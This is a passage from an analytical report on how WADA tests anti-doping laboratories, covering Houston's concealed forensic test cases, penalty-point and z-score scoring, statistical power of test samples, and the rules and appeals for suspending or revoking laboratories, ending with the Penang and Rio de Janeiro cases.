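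The comparison would be fair only if the two groups of samples were equally difficult. They may not be at present, since WADA makes a special effort to use volunteers' urine in the double-blind samples. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, used a more suitable design. They spiked some drug-free urine with drugs at levels typical of casual use, left the rest clean, and submitted samples both openly and in disguise to 50 commercial laboratories that had volunteered. WADA could do the same by splitting one batch between a blind round and a double-blind round.

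### Houston's concealed cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, has published unusually detailed results from concealed testing. The center began the programme in its toxicology section in September 2015 and later extended it to drugs, firearms, fingerprints, DNA and digital evidence. Before the programme began, analysts in nearly every American forensic laboratory knew when they were being tested, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015).

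A separate quality division makes the false cases. For a drink-driving case, its staff buy blood with a known alcohol content, remove the vendor's label and put the vials in the kit that police officers use. They take a name from a website that generates false names, pick a street address from an online map and invent a driving licence number. The case number comes from the police force's records system and matches the supposed date of the offence. For most other kinds of evidence, they take the item to the police property room, where it gets a barcode and stays until requested, like real evidence.

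By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 cases and the laboratory had completed 901 of them, Hundl and colleagues report. In 40 of these, firearms examiners knew that they were taking part in a check of a colleague's conclusions. That leaves 861 concealed cases, of which analysts recognised 51, or about 6 per cent:

| Type of work | Concealed cases completed | Recognised as tests | Share recognised |
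|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Developing fingerprints | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |

Mostly small details gave the tests away. Some forms were filled in too neatly for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing messily or with the wrong hand. One batch contained several blood kits with consecutive case numbers. Two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same drug sample and noticed that their spectra were almost identical. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would normally hold it. One firearms examiner identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never analysed it.

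The last case was a lucky guess, which the centre had encouraged by giving a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who correctly spotted a test. A wrong guess cost one dollar. The reward encouraged staff to report flaws in the disguise, which the quality division could then fix, but it also made them more watchful. Analysts without a reward might recognise fewer tests, or recognise them and not say so. Six per cent is therefore only a rough guide to what WADA could expect, though its laboratories see less paperwork that could arouse suspicion.

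The centre counted all 901 completed cases as satisfactory, but its definition of satisfactory was fairly generous. If no fingerprints appeared on an object, for example, the case passed as long as the analyst had used the right sequence of techniques. In another completed case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, and their analysis made that work impossible. The centre responded by adding another check. A declared sample sent straight to the drug analysts would probably not have revealed this fault, because it lay in how the request was handled, not in the chemistry.

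Houston also did not send the same material as declared tests, so its results cannot show whether its analysts would have done better if they had known they were being tested. The results do show that a working laboratory can run hundreds of blind tests and keep most of them hidden from its analysts.

The results also show that the organiser can be wrong about what a sample contains. In one case, an analyst found methamphetamine and cocaine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, because the quality division had contaminated it during preparation. In another, a cigarette contained too little of the drug PCP to detect. A supervisor reanalysed the samples to confirm the results. If the centre had assumed that it had prepared the samples correctly, it would have blamed analysts who had done nothing wrong.

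### Costs, deception and small numbers

People often object to concealed testing because of its cost. In Houston, supplies for it cost about 30,000 dollars in 2018, compared with about 28,000 for the declared tests that the centre bought from outside. Nearly all of the 30,000 dollars went on blood for the toxicology section. Other supplies cost little because the police provided drugs and guns that they were about to destroy. These figures leave out staff time, which is the larger expense. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme needs at least two full-time employees.

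For WADA, an excretion study needs volunteers, medical supervision and ethical approval, but one large batch of urine can supply all 30 laboratories. The disguise still has to be arranged separately for each laboratory, because the samples must come from a believable customer. WADA therefore depends on the cooperation of many anti-doping organisations. They have reason to help, since they pay for the laboratories' work and have few other ways to check it.

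Another objection is that concealed testing deceives staff. But staff in Houston and in WADA's network know that such tests exist, just not which samples are tests. Houston also asked police officers for permission to submit requests in their names and told them when it had done so. This seems a mild deception, and without it an employer or regulator would have to rely on how people perform when they know they are being tested.

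False cases can also do harm if they enter real records. Houston's quality staff kept their invented suspects' fingerprints in a local database and used only property and other non-violent crimes, because the laboratory's rules would otherwise have required it to send the prints to state or federal databases. Anti-doping organisations need similar care with ADAMS, so that a false sample does not end up in a real athlete's biological passport.

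The laboratories have been unhappy with the test programme, though not necessarily with concealment. In comments that WADA (2019) collected on a draft of the laboratory standard, the World Association of Anti-Doping Scientists called for fundamental changes to the sections on the test programme and on how WADA evaluates performance.

The most serious objection to WADA's double-blind testing is its small scale. Houston aimed for concealed tests equal to 5 per cent of each section's casework. At that rate, an anti-doping laboratory with the minimum workload would receive 150 double-blind samples a year instead of five, and the whole network would receive nearly 13,000. Excretion studies could hardly supply that many realistic positives. Houston itself ran few concealed tests in some fields; its firearms examiners received only 51 concealed cases between 2015 and 2021, according to CSAFE, an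 American research centre for forensic statistics.

Five double-blind samples can still be a good test of whether a laboratory misses positives, because the organiser can make all five positive. At the worldwide rate, a laboratory would have to receive about 650 athletes' samples to get five positives. If a laboratory missed one positive in three, spread evenly across substances, the five samples would have an 87 per cent chance of exposing it. Randomly rechecking 100 of its negatives, as in the earlier example, would have only about a one-in-three chance. If the laboratory were bad at detecting only one class of drug, the chance would depend on whether the five samples included that class.

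Small numbers of samples are a much bigger problem for measuring false adverse findings. Houston had no unsatisfactory results in the 810 concealed cases that analysts did not recognise, but even that record is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.4 per cent. Five double-blind samples a year, or even 150, cannot show that an anti-doping laboratory's rate is below one in a thousand, a rate that would make many positives wrong. Athletes have to rely on the confirmation procedure and the second reviewer for protection against rare false positives, while double-blind samples are much better at finding a laboratory that often misses drugs.

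## How are test results scored, and what can the scores detect?

WADA marks a laboratory's identifications of substances as right or wrong. For substances with a threshold, it also scores how close the laboratory's measurement is to the assigned value. It gives far more penalty points for wrong identifications than for poor measurements, and a few wrong identifications in a year can lead to suspension.

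### Errors in identification

Under the 2021 edition of WADA's laboratory standard, a laboratory receives penalty points for missing a drug only if the sample contained more of it than the level every laboratory must be able to detect. If the amount was between half that level and the full level, WADA may ask the laboratory to investigate but gives it no points. A result more than 15 days late also counts as a false negative, so a laboratory gains nothing by withholding a result it is unsure of.

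If a laboratory reports a false adverse finding in a test sample, WADA first checks whether the supplier or the organisation that delivered the sample made the mistake. If neither did, the laboratory has 15 days to send a corrective action report. If the false finding is in an athlete's sample, the laboratory has seven days and must immediately stop using the affected procedure.

The report has to identify the root cause, which is the underlying fault, not just its immediate effect. Suppose a laboratory finds a steroid in clean urine because traces of the previous sample remained in the instrument. The root cause might be that the written procedure sets too short a wash between samples. The laboratory would have to correct the procedure and take steps to prevent the fault from recurring.

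WADA may also order the laboratory to recheck positives from the previous 12 months. If the same fault caused other false findings, the laboratory gets no extra penalty points for them. This rule is sensible because extra points would give the laboratory a reason not to look hard for errors.

The 2021 edition sets these points for wrong identifications:

| Error | Initial points | If the laboratory reports it first | If it corrects the fault well and on time | If its correction is unsatisfactory |
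|---|---|---|---|---|
| False adverse finding with consequences for an athlete | 20 | No deduction | No deduction | Not applicable |
| Other false adverse finding, technical error | 20 | −5 | −10 | +5 |
| Other false adverse finding, clerical error | 15 | −5 | −10 | +10 |
| False negative finding | 10 | −5 | −5 | +5 |

A clerical error is an isolated slip, such as mistyping a result. It carries fewer penalty points than a technical error unless an athlete has suffered because of it. The points deduction for self-reporting does not apply to blind samples. A laboratory that finds and corrects its own miss in an athlete's sample therefore receives no penalty points, but it receives five for the same miss in a blind sample.

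Points expire after 12 months. WADA's experts recommend a suspension or an analytical testing restriction if a laboratory reaches 20 points in a single round of tests, or 20 in 12 months in either double-blind tests or routine work. They do the same if its total from all sources reaches 30 in 12 months.

### Should corrected errors still count?

Many laboratories disliked the points system. In WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories (ISL) Consultation* (2019), their association objected that a laboratory could be suspended for accumulated points months after WADA had accepted that the faults were corrected. It wanted WADA to judge the remaining risk instead, and suggested that WADA analyse the root causes of its own penalties. Peter Van Eenoo, director of the Ghent laboratory, wrote that WADA had suspended laboratories that no longer posed a risk, while others were hard to suspend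 because they had broken no rule.

Germany's anti-doping agency wanted to abolish suspension as a sanction. It said that under the rule then in force, two false negatives within 12 months led to a provisional suspension, which could ruin a laboratory financially even if both misses were in test samples and harmed nobody. It also pointed out that a laboratory with more samples has more chances to miss something.

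The objection is persuasive when a laboratory has corrected a single fault, but weaker when there were several unrelated faults in one year, because the laboratory probably has others that nobody has found.

WADA has kept counting corrected errors. WADA's 2027 edition moves the points table to a technical document on performance, but the standard itself still limits the number of errors. Under Article 7.1.1.1 f, the Laboratory Expert Advisory Group must recommend a restriction or suspension if a laboratory reaches any of these numbers within 12 months:

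| Independent errors | In EQAS alone | In EQAS and routine work together |
|---|---|---|
| False adverse findings | 2 | 3 |
| False negative findings | 3 | 4 |
| Both kinds combined | No separate limit | 4 |

These limits apply whatever the laboratory's points total, even if it has corrected every fault. They can be much stricter than the points system. Under the 2021 table, a laboratory could miss and correct five blind samples in a year, spread over several rounds, and have only 25 points. Three such misses, if independent, are enough to trigger the 2027 limits.

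Errors count as independent if they have different and unrelated root causes. If a laboratory misses two drugs because of one faulty extraction step, that counts as one error, but if the extraction caused only one miss and an analyst overlooked a signal for the other drug, that counts as two. The Laboratory Expert Advisory Group decides whether errors are independent, based on a satisfactory investigation of their causes.

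Since the laboratory carries out that investigation, it has an incentive to attribute all its errors to one cause. The rule also means that one bad method could produce many misses that count only once. WADA can still suspend such a laboratory if it fails to correct the fault, because that is a separate ground for suspension.

### Errors in measurement

For threshold substances, the 2021 edition uses a z-score, which expresses the laboratory's error as a multiple of a standard deviation that WADA sets in advance:

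z = (laboratory's mean − assigned value) ÷ target standard deviation

WADA truncates the z-score to one decimal place and ignores its sign when grading it. A score between 2 and 3 is questionable, and the laboratory must investigate but receives no penalty points. A score of 3 or more is unsatisfactory. For a threshold substance, the laboratory then receives five penalty points unless it corrects the problem properly.

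Suppose a substance has a threshold of 200 nanograms per millilitre and a decision limit of 233. WADA sends out a sample with an assigned value of 220, which laboratories should report as negative. One laboratory measures 245, 250 and 258, for a mean of 251. If the target standard deviation is 20, its z-score is 31 ÷ 20 = 1.55, which WADA records as 1.5 and classes as satisfactory.

But 251 is above the decision limit, so the laboratory would report an adverse finding. The 2021 edition does not count this as a false adverse finding if the assigned value is close to the decision limit and the z-score is below 3. This protects laboratories from a severe penalty for a small error near the limit, but what counts as small depends on the target standard deviation. If it were 10 instead of 20, the z-score would be 3.1, and the same report would count as a false adverse finding.

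WADA is even more lenient about the steroid profile. Laboratories measure six steroids in each urine sample, or 30 values in a round of five samples. Up to three of those values can have unsatisfactory z-scores without the laboratory getting any penalty points.

### Why WADA changed its method

None of the 1,350 quantitative results that laboratories reported in the first EQAS round of 2023 had a z-score of 3 or more in either direction. Meija and Barroso presented this as a sign that the existing method was conservative. If the results had been normally distributed with the target spread, three or four would have had scores that extreme, so the laboratories evidently agreed more closely than the target required.

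The target was so generous because WADA based it on the maximum measurement uncertainty it allowed, not on how much laboratories actually differed. *Measurement uncertainty in anti-doping quantitative analysis for prohibited threshold substances* (2012) reviews how measurement uncertainty is used to set decision limits and evaluate laboratories' test results. A fixed maximum is reasonable for judging whether a measurement is good enough for a doping case, but much less useful for noticing that one laboratory consistently measures higher than the others.

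WADA's calculations followed ISO 13528, the general standard for such test programmes, now titled *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison*. These methods did not account for some features of anti-doping data. In carbon isotope tests, which help to show whether a steroid is synthetic, laboratories state the uncertainty of each result, but the calculations did not use it. Most standard models also use the same error size at every concentration, whereas errors in steroid measurements grow with the amount of steroid.

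Meija, Possolo and colleagues (2024), in *New statistical framework for interlaboratory evaluation of anti-doping testing results by WADA*, set out a replacement designed for anti-doping tests. In Meija and Barroso's example, which concerns the specific gravity of urine (its density compared with water), the model splits each reported result into four parts:

reported result = consensus value + laboratory bias + measurement error + rounding error

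Each sample has one consensus value for all laboratories, and each laboratory has a bias that stays the same across samples. Measurement error varies from one result to the next, and rounding error arises because WADA requires laboratories to round this measurement.

Suppose the consensus value is 1.0150 and a laboratory has a bias of +0.0012. Its measurement error this time is −0.0003, so its instrument reads 1.0159. The laboratory rounds this to 1.016, which adds 0.0001.

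It takes several results to separate bias from measurement error, because bias pushes all of a laboratory's results in the same direction, while measurement error scatters them. Suppose a laboratory's z-scores in five samples are all around 1.5, which is satisfactory for each sample. If the laboratory had no bias and its results scattered as widely as the target allows, the average of the five scores would typically be within about 0.45 of zero. An average of 1.5 is more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

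The new Bayesian model starts with assumptions about how large each kind of error is likely to be, updates them with results from all laboratories and samples, and gives a range of plausible values for each laboratory's bias. In Meija and Barroso's example of one steroid in five urine samples, the model found significant bias in four laboratories. The conventional analysis, which compares the laboratories' rankings, flagged only two of them.

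That example shows that the model is more sensitive, but not that it is more often right, because nobody independently confirmed that the two extra laboratories were biased. Bias here means a difference from the consensus, which may itself be wrong.

Still, small biases can matter to athletes. If one laboratory measures high and another low, an athlete whose samples go to both could appear to have a changing steroid profile. In the 2019 consultation, the ITA proposed that one laboratory make control material for all the others, and that the others enter their results for it in ADAMS so that WADA could follow each laboratory's performance in real time. The ITA considered this especially important for the steroid profile.

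Under the new method, z-scores use the spread the model predicts instead of the maximum allowed uncertainty. If WADA keeps the limit at 3, more results will probably count as unsatisfactory, including some that are accurate enough for doping cases. WADA will therefore have to distinguish unfit laboratories from those that differ only slightly from the rest.

### What 20 samples a year can reveal

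Better statistics help much less with identification. A measurement shows how far off a laboratory was, but an identification is scored only as right or wrong, so the score does not show whether the laboratory nearly missed the drug. However, the 2021 edition requires laboratories to report their detection limits for the drugs they find in blind samples, which gives WADA some idea of how close they came to missing them.

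The table below estimates how likely the limit of three false negatives is to catch a poor laboratory. The figures are this report's own calculations, not WADA's. They assume that every sample contains a drug the laboratory should detect, and that the laboratory has the same chance of missing each one, independently of the others. Some real test samples are blank or too weak to count, so the last column shows the result if only 12 of the 20 contain such a drug.

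| Share of positives the laboratory misses | At least one miss in 20 | Three or more misses in 20 | Three or more misses in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 64% | 8% | 2% |
| 10% | 88% | 32% | 11% |
| 20% | 99% | 79% | 44% |

With 20 positives, a laboratory that misses one drug in five will probably reach the limit within a year. One that misses one in ten will usually stay below the limit in a given year, but has about an 86 per cent chance of reaching it at least once in five years. For a laboratory that misses one in 20, the five-year chance is about one in three.

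Good laboratories rarely reach the limit through bad luck. If all 30 missed 2 per cent of positives, about one of them would reach it every five years.

The test programme is better at getting laboratories to correct faults than at deciding which ones to suspend. A laboratory that misses one positive in ten will almost certainly miss at least one test sample in a year, and must then find out why. If it finds and fixes the cause, its miss rate should fall long before it reaches three misses. This is probably the best argument for the programme, and also supports the laboratories' view that correcting faults should matter more than adding up points.

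The table overstates the chance of finding faults, however, because real misses are not spread evenly across drugs. If a laboratory cannot detect one hormone, years may pass before a test sample contains it. Even if several samples contained it, the misses would share a root cause and count as one. The limit therefore works best against laboratories that are careless in many different ways.

EQAS includes too few test samples for its limit of two false adverse findings to reveal a low error rate. Even if all 20 samples a year were clean, a laboratory that wrongly reports one clean sample in a thousand as positive would reach the limit about once in 5,000 years. If it also analysed 3,000 athletes' samples a year, it would falsely accuse about three athletes annually. The laboratory could reach the separate limit of three, which also counts false findings from routine work, but only if someone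 proved that the findings were false.

WADA is right to treat a single false adverse finding as serious, because a second could take centuries to appear. Under the 2021 edition, one caused by a technical error halts a laboratory's progress through probation.

### Who may see the scores?

Under the 2027 edition, third parties, including accused athletes, cannot demand a laboratory's EQAS data for methods covered by its ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation.

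There are good reasons for some secrecy. If WADA published which laboratories had missed which drugs, athletes would know what to take and corrupt officials would know where to send the samples. Publishing details of double-blind samples might help laboratories recognise later ones. Laboratories might also report fewer of their own mistakes if they expected athletes' lawyers to use those reports in unrelated cases.

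Published scores could also easily mislead. If each of the 30 laboratories had a 5 per cent chance of missing any positive sample, and each analysed 20 positive test samples, then in a typical year about 11 would miss none, 11 would miss one, and eight would miss two or more. A league table would rank the first group far above the last, although all the laboratories were equally good.

But secrecy makes it hard for athletes to challenge poor work, particularly because hearing panels presume that an accredited laboratory followed the standard. A laboratory's record of false findings with the method used on an athlete's sample would be important evidence.

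The scores also matter to the organisations that pay for the tests. Douwe de Boer, an anti-doping consultant and expert witness, argued in The Analytical Scientist that some laboratories perform much better than the minimum standard, which creates "a kind of regional bias". An organisation that knows only that a laboratory is accredited cannot tell whether it is one of the better ones.

WADA's own work is also hard to check. Outsiders learned how lenient the old z-scores were only because Meija and Barroso presented the 2023 results. In the 2019 consultation, the South African laboratory complained that the experts who assigned points were not independent of the laboratories. Germany's agency and the Cologne laboratory wanted the supplier of test samples to be certified and to document every sample. These concerns are difficult to settle if only WADA and the laboratories can see the data.

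The 2027 edition makes an exception to the secrecy when a false adverse finding has had consequences for an athlete. The laboratory must then stop the affected analyses and inform its customers. WADA may also announce the problem publicly, but does not have to.

WADA could disclose more without helping dopers identify the weakest laboratories. It could publish yearly error rates for the whole network, with separate figures for blind and double-blind samples, and leave out the names of laboratories and rarely tested drugs. In a disputed case, it could give the hearing panel the laboratory's recent results for the method in question, under a duty of confidentiality. The panel would need the number of samples as well as the number of errors, because a perfect record in three samples is weak evidence that a method is reliable.

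## How is a laboratory suspended or revoked?

WADA can order a laboratory to correct a fault, bar it from some analyses, close it for months or make it apply again from the beginning. Article 4.6 of the 2021 edition governs these sanctions until the start of 2027, when Article 7 and Annex A of the 2027 edition replace it. Under both editions, the Laboratory Expert Advisory Group recommends a sanction, and WADA's leadership decides whether to impose it.

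### From correction to revocation

The mildest measure is corrective action. Under the 2027 edition, a laboratory must correct every departure from the standard, and WADA can decide to take no further action if the laboratory does so properly and promptly.

If a false adverse finding has had consequences for an athlete, such as a ban, disqualification, provisional suspension or public disclosure of the case, the laboratory must stop the affected analyses at once, without waiting for a decision from WADA. Even after the laboratory has corrected the fault, WADA may send it extra test samples or inspect it before letting it restart, both at the laboratory's expense. If the correction is late or inadequate, the expert group must recommend a restriction or suspension. The analyses then remain halted until the chair of WADA's Executive Committee has decided or, if the laboratory appeals, until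 CAS has.

At the Olympic Games and other major events, the laboratory has much less time. After any false adverse finding, it must stop using the method and find the root cause within 24 hours. Within 48 hours, it must correct the fault and reanalyse all the positives it has already reported with that method. If it fails, it has to stop testing at the event.

An analytical testing restriction bars a laboratory from using particular methods or testing for particular classes of substance. WADA normally uses it only for analyses outside the standard menus, which are the sets of tests that laboratories run on all samples taken in or out of competition. If a fault affects a standard menu, WADA normally suspends the whole laboratory, because otherwise a second laboratory would have to run the missing tests on every sample of that type. A laboratory that cannot reliably detect one common steroid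 may have to stop all testing.

Suspension closes the laboratory to anti-doping organisations, at first for up to six months. The 2027 edition lists 18 grounds for a restriction or suspension, and many have nothing to do with wrong results. Besides too many points or false findings, they include:

- losing ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation or independence from sport and government
- analysing too few samples or doing too little research
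- having no director, or losing too many experienced staff
- often reporting late without a valid reason
- breaching the code of ethics or refusing to cooperate with WADA.

Another ground is failure to comply with any requirement of the standard, so WADA has a great deal of discretion.

Revocation is permanent. Most of its grounds are repeated or unresolved versions of those for suspension, such as a second suspension or a fault that remains when a suspension ends. Others justify revocation on their own, such as analysing athletes' samples while suspended or a key employee's conviction for a crime that affects the laboratory's work. A laboratory that repeatedly reports false adverse findings with consequences for athletes must lose its accreditation even if they all had the same root cause, because the rule that related errors count as one does not apply here.

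### Who decides, and who gets a hearing?

The chair of the Executive Committee can restrict or suspend a laboratory, but only the full committee can revoke its accreditation. What a laboratory can do before the decision depends on the sanction and the reason for it. Under the 2027 edition, the possibilities are:

| Situation | Meeting with the expert group | Disciplinary committee | Appeal to CAS |
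|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction or suspension for reaching the maximum points | No | No | Yes |
| Restriction or suspension for failing to correct the fault behind a false adverse finding with consequences for an athlete | No | No | Yes |
| Restriction or suspension on other grounds | On request | Yes | Yes |
| Revocation of a laboratory in good standing | On request | Yes | Yes |
| Revocation of a laboratory already restricted or suspended | No | Yes | Yes |

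A laboratory that accepts the recommended sanction gives up its right to appeal. When the Moscow laboratory accepted its revocation in April 2016, the decision took effect immediately, according to WADA (2016).

When a laboratory reaches the maximum points, its case skips the disciplinary committee, even though the points added up to reach that total depend on judgements. Under the 2021 table, for example, someone has to decide whether an error was technical or clerical and whether the laboratory corrected it well. A laboratory that disagrees must go straight to CAS, after the suspension has begun.

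In other cases, the laboratory can meet the expert group and present evidence that it has fixed its faults. If the evidence is satisfactory, the group must drop its recommendation. This rule is hard to reconcile with the limits on independent false findings, which apply even to corrected faults. A laboratory with three corrected misses in a year could cite the rule on meetings, and WADA could cite its official comment on the limits.

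If the two sides do not agree, WADA's director general appoints a three-person disciplinary committee for the case. The chair must be a lawyer, and at least one member must be an expert on anti-doping laboratories. No member may have a conflict of interest. Members of the expert group may sit on the committee only if the group has not discussed the case. In practice this should exclude them all, because the committee meets only after the group has made a recommendation.

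The committee can make its recommendation from the documents, without holding a hearing. It may recommend a restriction or suspension of up to six months, revocation, a private warning or no sanction, and WADA's leadership then decides. Because WADA brings the case, appoints the committee and decides the outcome, CAS is the first body outside WADA to rule on it. The laboratory and WADA can also agree to skip the committee and take the case directly to a CAS panel.

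While the committee is working, the chair of the Executive Committee may provisionally suspend the laboratory, and the laboratory cannot appeal the suspension. If the expert group still wants to revoke an active laboratory's accreditation after the meeting, it must recommend a provisional suspension. The committee's proceedings should then take place within 45 days, but the standard gives no remedy if WADA misses this target.

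A final suspension takes effect as soon as the laboratory receives the decision. A revocation takes effect a month later, but the laboratory stays suspended in the meantime. The laboratory has 21 days to appeal either decision to CAS, and nothing in Article 7 lifts a suspension while the appeal is pending.

### What happens to the samples

Under the 2027 edition, a suspended laboratory must stop all analyses and give WADA the codes of all samples it holds. It must store the samples properly and may not throw any away without WADA's written approval. Within 30 days, it must arrange for another laboratory to take over the unfinished work. This covers unopened samples, samples under analysis, suspicious samples awaiting confirmation and confirmed positives not yet reported. The anti-doping organisation that ordered the tests chooses the new laboratory, which starts again from the A bottle.

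The suspended laboratory pays for the transport and for any analysis costs above the price already agreed. If it breached the code of ethics, it also has to reimburse the organisation for the reanalysis.

A suspension does not cancel the results that a laboratory has already reported. Which of them another laboratory rechecks depends on the reason for the suspension:

| Reason for suspension | Stored samples with reported results that another laboratory receives |
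|---|---|
| Breach of the code of ethics | All |
| False adverse findings | Positives for the same class of substances, found with the same confirmation procedure |
| False negative findings | Negatives that the same fault may have affected |
| Other reasons | Positives for which someone requests a B analysis |

In the last case, the new laboratory repeats the A analysis before it opens the B bottle, so these athletes are better protected than usual against a faulty method.

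Negative results are rechecked only if the laboratory's own investigation shows that other samples may have been affected. This is a weakness, because the laboratory may be too incompetent to realise how far a fault reaches, or too dishonest to say. WADA can still use its general power to remove stored samples.

Blood for the Athlete Biological Passport is an exception, because the cells deteriorate too quickly to send elsewhere. A suspended laboratory may analyse blood collected before its suspension, even if WADA suspended it from this particular analysis. The laboratory must mention the suspension in its report, so that those who judge the athlete's blood values can take it into account.

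A laboratory under a restriction follows similar steps, but only for the affected analyses. It sends those to another laboratory and continues the rest.

### The way back

A suspended laboratory still takes part in the test programme. WADA may also send it additional samples or inspect it, at the laboratory's expense. WADA lifts the suspension once it is satisfied that the laboratory has fixed the problem. Under the 2027 edition, it can do this before the suspension period ends.

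If the laboratory is not ready after six months but has a good reason for the delay, the chair of the Executive Committee can extend the suspension by up to six more months. A suspension should not exceed 12 months in total unless WADA has begun revocation proceedings or decides otherwise. If the faults remain at the end of the extension, the expert group must recommend revocation.

After revocation, a laboratory has to begin again as an applicant, which can mean years without accreditation. The Executive Committee can shorten the process in "exceptional circumstances", but the standard does not define them.

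A WADA suspension does not automatically end a laboratory's ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation. That accreditation covers only competence in particular tests, whereas WADA may suspend a laboratory for analysing too few samples or publishing too little research. The suspension only stops the laboratory from testing for organisations that have signed the Code, and it may have other customers, such as hospitals, who rely on its ISO/IEC 17025 certificate.

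### A hypothetical suspension

Suppose a laboratory misses drugs in three test samples, in February, May and August 2027, for three unrelated reasons. It has reached the limit for independent false negatives but not the maximum points, so it is entitled to a disciplinary committee. The case could then go as follows:

- **1 September 2027:** WADA tells the laboratory that the expert group intends to recommend suspension. The laboratory asks for a meeting.
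- **15 September:** The laboratory shows that it has corrected two of the three faults. The group maintains its recommendation, and the laboratory rejects it.
- **20 September:** The chair of the Executive Committee suspends the laboratory provisionally. The committee's proceedings should take place by 4 November.
- **27 September:** WADA sends the case file to the committee and the laboratory.
- **4 October:** The laboratory replies, on the last of the seven days it has for this.
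- **11 October:** WADA responds, also after seven days.
- **20 October:** The committee holds a hearing. If the sample rules apply from the provisional suspension, the laboratory must also have arranged its transfers by now.
- **3 November:** The committee recommends a six-month suspension, at the end of the 14 days allowed.
- **12 November:** The chair of the Executive Committee, who has ten days to decide, imposes the suspension.
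- **3 December:** The period for appealing to CAS ends.
- **12 May 2028:** The suspension ends if the laboratory has corrected the third fault. With a full extension, it could last until 12 November.

By the time the laboratory can appeal, it has been closed for 53 days, and nothing in the rules requires WADA to count those days toward the six months. If it had reached the maximum points instead, there would have been no meeting or committee, but it could have appealed to CAS as soon as the chair suspended it. The longer procedure gives a laboratory more chances to explain itself, but it can delay the first ruling by anyone outside WADA.

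### What the laboratories wanted changed

In WADA's 2019 consultation, the laboratories' association wanted suspension and revocation to become consistent, transparent and fair. It wrote that WADA had responded to perceived quality problems with harsher penalties, and that three years of suspensions and revocations had shown this was not working. It also said that laboratory staff were "frustrated and down trodden".

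Henrique Pereira of the Rio de Janeiro laboratory argued that suspension should be a last step, taken only when there was a clear risk of havoc in the anti-doping system. He warned that a suspended laboratory might never reopen. His fear is reasonable, because a laboratory with the minimum workload would lose the work of testing about 1,500 samples in six months while still paying its staff and the costs of the suspension. Its customers might also stay with the laboratories that replaced it.

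But a laboratory that makes serious errors can harm athletes while WADA waits for it to improve. WADA could reduce this conflict by using restrictions more often, including for methods on the standard menu. Another laboratory would then have to analyse part of each sample, which would be slow and expensive, but the restricted laboratory could continue the work it does competently. For a short period, that might be better than closing it completely.

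The laboratories also objected to a draft clause that would have made their accreditation depend on their host country's annual payment to WADA. Several national anti-doping agencies and the governments of Canada and Australia agreed with them. Under the clause, a government could have put pressure on a laboratory by withholding the money. Peter Van Eenoo of the Ghent laboratory asked whether WADA wanted to risk "a second Russian scandal". Neither the 2021 nor the 2027 edition lists unpaid contributions as grounds for suspending a laboratory.

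WADA's 2021 edition also fills two gaps that laboratories had pointed out. The Swiss laboratory had asked for rules on voluntary closure, and Van Eenoo had asked what would happen to samples and records after a revocation.

The 2027 edition changes the procedure further:

| Subject | 2021 edition | 2027 edition |
|---|---|---|
| False adverse finding with consequences for an athlete | The expert group recommends a sanction | The laboratory first gets a chance to correct the fault |
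| Limits on false findings in test samples alone | Apply to each round | Apply to any 12 months |
| Laboratory proves at the meeting that it has corrected its faults | No fixed effect | The expert group must drop its recommendation |
| Initial tests under way when a suspension begins | The laboratory finishes them in some cases | Another laboratory takes over |
| Public notice of a suspension | Terms, length and nature of the fault | Terms and length |
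| Appeals about extensions | Against an extension | Against a refusal to extend |

The changes partly meet the association's demands. Corrections now count for more, but the limits on false findings are stricter because errors accumulate across rounds. WADA also no longer has to announce what a suspended laboratory did wrong, which makes this part of the procedure less transparent. Athletes need this information to judge whether their earlier results from that laboratory are in doubt.

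The change to appeals about extensions makes sense because refusing to extend a suspension can harm a laboratory more than extending it. A laboratory would usually want its suspension to end sooner, but if it is not ready and WADA refuses an extension, the next step may be revocation.

### The Penang appeal

CAS has ruled on the revocation of a laboratory in Penang, Malaysia, that had wrongly reported positive tests for the steroid nandrolone. One of the athletes affected, the Egyptian footballer Hossam Ghaly, then at the Saudi club Al-Nassr, disputed his February 2010 result but served a one-month ban before he was cleared, according to Fox Sports' *WADA lab errors falsely accused athletes of doping*. Two other footballers in the Middle East also served suspensions.

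An American marathon runner avoided a ban only because athletics' world governing body and American anti-doping officials did not trust the laboratory's result. The laboratory had not considered how a contraceptive pill might have affected her urine, according to Daily News Egypt's *WADA lab errors falsely accused athletes of doping*.

The laboratory appealed against the loss of its accreditation, but a panel of three lawyers dismissed the appeal. The panel found that the laboratory's mistakes showed a "serious lack of competence" and could have ended careers, Fox Sports reported. It also noted that the errors were discovered only through the athletes' efforts and other laboratories' investigations.

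The panel's reasoning supports the laboratories' view that sanctions should reflect the risk a laboratory poses, although it did not help the laboratory in this case. It also shows that corrective action can begin only after someone notices the error.

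## What do Rio de Janeiro and other suspensions show?

The Rio de Janeiro laboratory's troubles, like Penang's, began with a false positive that people outside WADA exposed. The laboratory reported testosterone in an out-of-competition sample that the Brazilian beach volleyball player Pedro Solberg gave in May 2011, according to *Rio drug testing lab under investigation following false positive test* (Degun, 2011). The international volleyball federation provisionally suspended him, but lifted the suspension a month later because the laboratory was slow to analyse the B sample.

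When the laboratory did analyse Solberg's B sample, it reported testosterone again. The federation's experts questioned the paperwork and ordered retests in Cologne, which showed that the sample was clean. (Degun writes that it had no traces of testosterone, but he presumably means synthetic testosterone, since urine normally contains the natural kind.) The B analysis had repeated the error, which was found because the federation doubted its own evidence.

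### One method, then the whole laboratory

WADA barred the Rio laboratory from isotope ratio mass spectrometry from 18 January 2012 but let it continue its other work, according to WorldofVolley's *WADA suspends Rio lab accreditation for IRMS testing*. WADA called this a partial suspension, which today would be an analytical testing restriction.

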